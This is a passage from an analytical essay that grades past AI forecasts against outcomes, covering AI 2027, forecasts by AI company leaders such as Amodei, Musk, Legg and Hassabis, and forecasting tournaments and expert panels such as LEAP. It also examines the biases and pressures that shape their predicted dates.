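Forecasts based on the time horizon have done better over short periods than most of the forecasts in earlier sections. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative, but METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to her original median. METR was using new tasks by then, which makes the match less exact.

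AI 2027 made enough concrete predictions for its authors to grade them. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, after more data came in, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%. At 65%, the scenario's single year from automated coding to superintelligence would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029.

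The averages combine very different results. By the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up from AI coding tools was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by early 2026, while the leading companies' revenue was 80% of the predicted level and later exceeded the prediction. The forecasters also chose the measures and did the grading. Even so, being too fast by a quarter or a third is a small error compared with the 2023 survey's ninefold error about mathematics.

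In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Alexander judged in 2025 that someone who missed the publication date could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. This is good evidence that Kokotajlo can anticipate the next few years of AI products and benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about how quickly automated coders would lead to superintelligence, because nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of that step.

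## What people inside AI companies say

The AI Futures Project moved its dates in November 2026 largely because of an estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. Anthropic kept most of the evidence for that estimate secret. People who work at AI companies see such evidence every day, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously, but many of them have money or a career that depends on AGI arriving soon.

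### What insiders can see

Companies usually finish a model months before outsiders can use it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months in 2022, which let OpenAI's ChatGPT come out first. During those months, Anthropic's staff knew how well a chatbot could work, while most people had never used a good one.

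Insiders also know which experiments failed, how many chips their company has ordered, and how much of its research AI already does. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's share of the research the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. They think companies can measure it far better than outsiders can, but may not want competitors or regulators to see the results.

Inside knowledge has occasionally been useful over much longer periods. In 2019 and 2020, Amodei and some colleagues at OpenAI noticed that language models kept improving as they used more computation and data. The models they tested cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train. They predicted that the trend would continue for models costing up to $10 billion, and so far it has.

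Other people at OpenAI could see the same results, and by Amodei's account many were unconvinced. His group's advantage was therefore mostly in how it interpreted the evidence. Such disagreement seems common, since Sarma and colleagues report that people in the same organization who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. An outsider who hears two insiders disagree can't easily tell which one is interpreting the evidence well.

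Most private information also goes out of date quickly. Someone who has used a model six months before its release knows a lot about the coming year, but has no such access to the models of 2030. Insiders should therefore be best at predicting what AI will do within a year or two, and the dates for several of those predictions have now passed.

### Forecasts that have come due

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant.

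The first forecast was badly wrong if he meant all the code in the world. The Information checked it after six months by asking Claude, which estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. This estimate is rough, but even twice the production share would be far below 90%.

A more generous reading is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic, and he later defended the forecast this way. He said it was "absolutely true now" at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Seven months after the original forecast, Greenblatt examined the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that it was probably still false even at Anthropic.

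The forecast came true soon afterwards for the heaviest users. By late January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). Cherny has an obvious interest in promoting Claude Code, but engineers at OpenAI gave similar accounts. On the generous reading, the 90% forecast was probably a few months late, and the forecast of "essentially all" code was roughly on time for leading engineers.

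A correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would still be weak evidence about AGI. According to a comment quoting him on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guessed that engineers were less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Amodei put the gain at roughly tenfold, so their estimates for the same milestone differ by a factor of at least five.

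Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was vaguer. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Because Altman wrote "may", almost no outcome could prove him wrong. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* nevertheless reported his statement as a prediction that agents "will" join the workforce.

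Altman was right if he meant that agents would change how some companies produce software, as Cherny's experience shows, but wrong if he meant agents that a company could employ like junior staff. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, applied that second standard in October 2025 and thought the "year of agents" was more likely to take a decade (Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

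Altman also wrote in the post that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME linked this to OpenAI's usual definition of AGI. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, Altman was claiming that AGI needed only grind, not a new insight. The claim would be false if AGI turned out to require a new idea, but it doesn't include a date.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, made a much bolder forecast in April 2024. He expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In the same interview he said that AI "smarter than the smartest human" was "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024), which extends the deadline to April 2026. The blogger jessicata, who scores AI predictions every year, judged the forecast mostly false but noted that AI's uneven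 abilities made it hard to evaluate. The forecast also failed by the later deadline, since AI systems in April 2026 still lacked many ordinary human skills.

By then Musk had already made a new forecast. In 2025 he said that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and no known system comes close to meeting that definition.

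Insiders have also been too cautious. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later. OpenAI knew more about its own models than any outsider, yet its forecast for discoveries of this kind was more than a year too late.

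Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, was closer when he predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. If METR's time horizon is a fair test, his prediction was correct at a 50% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. But the best models had reached only about three hours at an 80% success rate by April, so he was wrong by that standard.

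| Forecast | Due | Strict reading | Generous reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any person | end of 2025, or April 2026 | wrong | mostly wrong |
| Altman, 2025: agents join the workforce | end of 2025 | wrong | right for some software companies |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | wrong | probably a few months late |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | wrong | right for leading engineers |
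| Schrittwieser, 2025: AI works alone for a full day | mid-2026 | wrong at 80% success | right at 50% success |
| OpenAI, 2025: very small discoveries | end of 2026 | right | right, but far too cautious |
| Musk, 2025: superintelligence | end of 2026 | almost certainly wrong | almost certainly wrong |

In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* graded Altman's forecast, Musk's 2024 forecast and Amodei's 90% forecast as missed. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled came true. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", so its forecasts are a poor sample of what insiders think. Todd found that the forecasts of company leaders as a group were only slightly too early.

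In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had improved roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". Two years is the full width of the range he gave in March 2025, when he was 70% to 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two to four years. The same error would be small in a forecast for 2050. Also in 2025, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That was earlier than its chief executive's range, and jessicata's quotation of the prediction includes no probability.

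In 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he expected AGI in three to five years, which meant 2028 to 2030. In 2026 he expected it within two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, and said that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the new range is inside the old one. It is too early to check whether his forecast is right.

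Hassabis has also kept the same demanding standard for AGI. He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes to test for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. His 2025 forecast also used general relativity as a benchmark. If his forecast proves wrong, it will be harder to explain away than Altman's forecast about agents.

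### Shane Legg and 2028

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind and now its chief AGI scientist, has given roughly the same date for AGI for more than twenty years. According to TIME, he settled on 2028 while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Legg has said both that this happened in 1999 and that it happened in about 2001. DeepMind was founded in 2010, so he did not base his date on private information from an AI company.

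Legg first published his forecast for human-level AI as a probability distribution in December 2009. He described the distribution as log-normal, with a long tail of late dates, a peak in 2025 and a mean of 2028. His 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036 (Al Fin, 2009, *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*).

Legg explained his reasoning to Patel in an October 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He expected computing power and the quantity of data to grow exponentially for decades. This would increase the value of algorithms that could use them, so people would probably find such algorithms. He expected that researchers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime during the 2020s, and he thought this would eventually make AGI possible.

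Much of this has happened. Legg's intermediate predictions were also decent, though somewhat early. In 2009 he expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second to be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer officially reached that speed until 2022. In 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The closest match, DeepMind's Gato, appeared in 2022. Legg's views were also unfashionable. He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had thought he was "pretty crazy". In 2023 both moved to forecasts of five to 20 years.

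Legg's forecast has changed more than his constant date suggests. In 2009, his 90% interval left about a 5% chance that AI would arrive after 2036. In 2011, he told Kruel in an interview that there was a 10% chance it would arrive after 2050. The answers were only about two years apart, so his estimate of a long delay seems to have depended on the question as much as the surveyed researchers' estimates did.

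A forecaster who keeps the same date as time passes is also changing their opinion. Without new information, they should rule out the years that have passed without AGI and spread the remaining probability over later years. The table below applies this to Legg's 2009 curve, measured from the start of 2010.

| When Legg gave a forecast | Deadline | Chance implied by his 2009 curve | Chance he gave |
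| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | end of 2028 | 49% | 50% |
| December 2025 | end of 2028 | 35% | 50% |
| November 2026 | end of 2027 | 14% | 65% |

The last forecast comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and Legg called the figure provisional. The 2009 curve gave a 57% chance of AGI before 2028, but about 50% of the total had already gone by late November 2026. The chance left for the next 13 months was therefore

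$$\frac{0.57 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 14\%.$$

Legg's move from 14% to 65% is equivalent to updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11, assuming he was still predicting the same event. His 2023 forecast was almost exactly what his old curve implied, but by late 2026 he thought AGI was far more likely to arrive soon.

In 2011 Legg called "human level" a "rather vague term". By 2023 he defined AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically do, and he would accept that it had arrived once people who deliberately looked for gaps could no longer find any. In December 2025 he distinguished minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from full AGI, which covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according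 to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

Legg's "minimal AGI" is very close to his 2023 definition of AGI, and StationLM's notes on the podcast indicate that it is what he means by AGI, so the word "minimal" is not good evidence that he lowered the bar to save his date. His 2009 wording is too loose to show whether "human-level AI" meant minimal AGI or what he now calls full AGI. His date has held steady if he meant minimal AGI, but has slipped by three to six years if he meant full AGI. His consistency is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if he had defined the milestone at the start.

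If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, Legg will deserve a lot of credit, but people will also have picked out his forecast after the fact. Published predictions of AGI span so many decades that a few will look accurate whenever it arrives. A failed forecast wouldn't count for much either. Legg told Patel that he expected people to say in 2029 that he had been wrong, and he answered them in advance: "Come on, I said 50% chance."

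### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Legg and Hassabis founded the same laboratory and have access to much the same information, yet they seem to disagree about when full AGI will arrive. In December 2025 Legg thought minimal AGI was about two years away, which puts full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis, whose standard for AGI is close to Legg's standard for full AGI, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Legg has since become more optimistic, so the gap may have narrowed.

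In autumn 2026 Google DeepMind also gave two different accounts of whether AI was speeding up its own research. In the first, which Decrypt reported in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company said AI had not sped it up significantly. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organizational investment.

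Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. Suppose each year's progress takes 50% more research effort than the last, because researchers have already made the easiest improvements. If AI supplies the extra effort, it is a major factor in the gains, but the index rises at the same speed as before. AI would be preventing a slowdown, and a forecaster could reasonably keep extending the existing trend. Alternatively, Kavukcuoglu may have meant that progress had sped up since the October account, in which case a forecaster should expect AGI sooner.

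METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic was ahead of Google in automating research or whether METR and Google measured different things.

### Pressures on the dates

Critics most often point to fundraising, which mainly gives insiders a reason to name earlier dates. AI companies must pay for chips long before those chips earn a profit, and investors are more willing to wait if they expect AGI soon. That expectation also supports the share prices of listed companies. But executives who keep missing dates lose credibility, which should discourage them from naming very early ones. The spending also shows that many of them are sincere. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a set of informed bets by people who have something to lose, although people can sincerely believe in a bet and still lose money.

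Political goals can push insiders' forecasts earlier or later. In the interview where he made his forecasts about code, Amodei also argued for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which are more urgent if AGI is close. A company that fears regulation may instead prefer to describe its AI as an ordinary product that still needs a lot of human help.

Recruitment probably makes insiders' public predictions of AGI earlier. Talented engineers can choose between employers, and many would rather join a project that is about to change the world than one that might do so in 2050. The people who accept are also more likely to believe in early AGI already. Anthropic's founders came from the group at OpenAI that was among the first to accept that larger models would keep getting better, so it would be surprising if they disagreed about it now. AI Impacts described this selection effect, which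 would occur even if every insider were honest, with its example of the optimistic students.

Journalists and readers then choose whom to quote. jessicata scored predictions about AI in 2025 and found that most had overestimated its progress, but she warned that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Newspapers add to this bias because a forecast of modest improvement makes a poor headline. Reporters can also remove the uncertainty from a forecast, as NDTV did when it changed Altman's "may" to "will".

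Shared beliefs, by contrast, can move everyone's forecasts earlier or later. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and had talked with him on and off about AGI safety. Leaders who have discussed these questions with each other for twenty years do not provide independent opinions, even when they run competing companies. Twenty years ago, most AI researchers thought Legg's date was absurd, so agreeing with them would have pushed forecasts later.

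Vague terms make it harder to show that a forecast of an early date was wrong, though they don't bias dates in either direction. Amodei could defend his forecast that AI would write 90% of code because he had not said whose code he meant. If he had named a group of companies and a way of counting, people could have agreed by October 2025 on whether he was right.

Most of these pressures make the public dates earlier, but a reader can't correct for them by adding a year or two to whatever insiders say. Musk has been much too early and Amodei slightly early, while OpenAI was too late about scientific discoveries, so a correction that suits one speaker would make another's forecast worse.

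### Former staff and statements against interest

Forecasts by people who have left AI companies don't help much in predicting when AGI will arrive, though they may seem more trustworthy because these people no longer have to please investors or managers. Three former members of OpenAI gave dates about eight years apart. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, Kokotajlo treated 2027 as the most likely year when he published AI 2027, and Karpathy thought in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away.

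People who leave AI companies can also acquire new interests, as Aschenbrenner did when he founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Those who resign because they fear AGI are more likely to expect it soon than colleagues who see no reason to leave, so their warnings overrepresent early dates. Former employees' inside knowledge also goes out of date, because a year after they resign, the public can usually use better models than the unreleased ones they saw.

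A statement against the speaker's interest should carry more weight, because the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. In January 2025, OpenAI employees, including Altman, posted teasers for new models online, and some readers concluded that the company had already built AGI. Two weeks after writing that OpenAI knew how to build it, Altman told these readers to cut their expectations "100x" (Fortune, 2025). His denial is believable because the rumor was flattering to OpenAI. But it only ruled out AGI that already existed or was about to appear, which few forecasters expected. Altman also had a reason to lower expectations before a product launch, because customers who expect too much are easily disappointed.

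Google DeepMind's October account is a stronger example, because a company that sells AI might be expected to boast about how much its AI speeds up research. But Google may have been trying to reassure regulators, so its motive is uncertain. The 88% figure is useful whatever the motive, because it describes work that has already happened and an auditor with access to the company's records could check it.

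## Short-range forecasts that can already be scored

Insiders choose what to predict and how vaguely to word it, so their record is a poor test of forecasting skill. Three exercises since 2022 are a better test, because the organizers asked many people the same questions and decided beforehand how to score most of the answers. The deadlines for many of those questions have now passed. All three exercises also collected views on AGI or on AI's long-run dangers, so they give some evidence of whether people who predict the next year well can be trusted about later decades.

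### The Persuasion Tournament and the Olympiad gold medal

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the superforecasters' inputs for the biological anchors model, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

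In one question, forecasters estimated when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to this outcome and to the scores AI achieved on three benchmarks.

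| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But all four resulted from one development, the rapid improvement of language models, so the fair ratio is closer to the two to four that each outcome gives alone.

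The experts' advantage disappears outside AI. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from the specialists and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In these cases the specialists expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology. Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI experts may have understood something about AI that the superforecasters missed, or they may just have been optimistic about their own field, as specialists often are, at a time when it happened to advance quickly.

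Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either. The institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suited these rules.

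The tournament also includes a question, still open, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1. Both groups consider the second outcome far more likely, and it would provide almost no evidence about which of them understood AGI better.

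### The AI Digest survey of 2025

In the second exercise, around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far sooner than the researchers in Grace's surveys did.

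Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, meaning a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The last column below gives the share of ranges that contained the outcome.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
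| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

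About 81% of the forecast ranges, pooled across the five benchmarks, contained the outcome, which is almost exactly the share expected from well-calibrated forecasts. However, only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and five outcomes from a single year are a small sample.

The FrontierMath result was also partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% too high, so the errors partly canceled. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which put the same questions to people on a forecasting website, reports a FrontierMath forecast of 65.7% from 15 forecasters. Its revenue forecast, from eight people, was $16.3 billion, nearly the same as AI Digest's.

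The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' revenue was around $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct starting figure would give only $19.2 billion. The respondents expected HLMI soon, yet their revenue forecasts were almost half too low. They also overestimated public concern, expecting more than three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did.

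The respondents' forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings had mixed results. They gave a 65% chance that the company would raise its rating for model autonomy from low to medium, and only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high. OpenAI did both. Many respondents had reasoned that models would struggle to invent new weapons, but the company's rule for a high rating also covered meaningful help for people with only basic training, which they had thought unlikely.

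### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute began the three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work at AI companies.

Sarma and colleagues hope to learn which experts update well on new evidence by questioning the same people repeatedly. So far the updates have been small. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means a technology of the decade and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across all participants,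 11% lowered their forecast by more than a point, even though AI beat most of the panel's expectations during those nine months.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also helps to explain why group forecasts are so wide. Roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from their individual uncertainty, and roughly half came from their disagreement with one another. Profession explains little of the disagreement, because economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same answers as groups.

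The panel's forecasts of AI ability have mostly been too slow. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. One reason for caution, raised in a reader's comment on the article, is that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

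The median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, that is about 4% in the first year. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the forecast. The experts' forecast was better than the median of about 2054 in the December 2024 researcher survey, though substantial help is an easier target than a complete solution.

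### How the 2026 time-horizon forecast fared

The Forecasting Research Institute asked in its spring 2026 survey how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best measured model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, the increase from 1.5 hours was about nine tenths of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

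Some of this error arose because panelists lacked recent news. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so the model that almost met the year-end forecast probably existed while panelists were still answering. They may have been forecasting from an outdated figure, as AI Digest's respondents did with revenue.

The forecast was also low for an avoidable reason. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. That was METR's original estimate from March 2025, but by January 2026 its data for models released since 2023 gave a doubling time of 131 days. At that faster rate, the 80% horizon would have reached about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Todd, also on the panel, predicted six hours.

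The panel also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, seven-month doublings would reach eight hours in about September 2027. A date of 2030 requires the doubling time to rise to more than two years, while 2028 requires much less of a slowdown. The experts may have had reasons to expect a long slowdown, or many of them may have answered the two questions separately without comparing the results, as respondents to the researcher survey seem to have done with HLMI and FAOL.

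### An AGI date that depends on a vote

The spring 2026 survey also asked about AGI. The panel's definition has two parts:

- A commercially available AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

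The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median of 2047.

Quoting this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out that the dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100. The overall chance for each date is therefore lower. The last column below estimates it by multiplying the two median answers, which is only approximate because they come from separate questions.

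| Experts' forecast for | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s, seven or eight years after the headline date.

The event also requires people to agree, which might happen well after the technology exists. Suppose that in 2035 an AI meets the definition in all but a few occupations that are hard to test. Some panelists would accept it as AGI and others would hold out, possibly for years. The forecast therefore combines a prediction about AI with one about how quickly experts will accept it, and the two can't be separated using the published figures. The institute chose this kind of event because researchers can settle it by asking people, while there is no agreed test for AGI itself. But the project is due to end in 2028, so respondents considering a date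 like 2050 have to imagine a panel that may no longer meet.

### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

An earlier question about the panel's future opinions caused confusion. In its first round, LEAP described three scenarios for 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match to 2030.

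The experts predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. As titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, these are different quantities. Someone who is 51% sure that a volcano will erupt should predict that nearly every volcanologist will later say it did.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This expert thinks that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 20% would choose it even if it did not. The average share to expect is

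$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%.$$

The panel scores these answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average, here 36%. An expert who has the same view of the panel but answers 23% must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. The published figure could therefore have been several times higher than the probability experts had in mind, or roughly right if most of them misread the question as asking for that probability. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it, and titotal suspects others did too, because the question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages.

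By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended asking about the panel, saying that it separates a stubborn person's own view from their prediction of what the wider group will say, and lets researchers reward accuracy. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but the answer is still not a probability. It seems best to follow titotal's suggestion of asking people for their own probability, then adding a second question that researchers can score. The 2026 AGI question avoids this particular mistake because respondents gave the probability of a majority.

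Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the "slow" scenario described considerable progress, including AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. The lack of a slower option might have biased answers toward faster progress. A co-author of the report replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened.

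The concern about wording was reasonable, but Bouchard's own forecast now looks poor. In late 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. In that scenario, AI rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems. Within a year of the forecast, AI had solved Navier–Stokes and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. It is much less certain that the scenario's household robots will arrive by the end of 2030.

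### Which groups were too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. A reader who took a leader's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

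Todd includes his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's volunteers had forecast 40% for the end of 2025 more than half a year before Todd made his prediction, so a self-selected crowd of enthusiasts beat a carefully chosen panel on this question, despite forecasting further ahead.

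Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Forecasts of wider economic effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there has been none.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. On a steady logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next step to add another two points will guess far too low.

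His ranking is useful but covers only one period, when AI progressed faster than its earlier trends. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have looked good, much as Dreyfus did while progress was slow. The verdict on company leaders also depends on reading their forecasts generously, because Musk, Altman and Amodei all missed their dates on a strict reading. The order of the groups may already be changing, since by spring 2026 LEAP's superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks and AGI earlier than its experts did.

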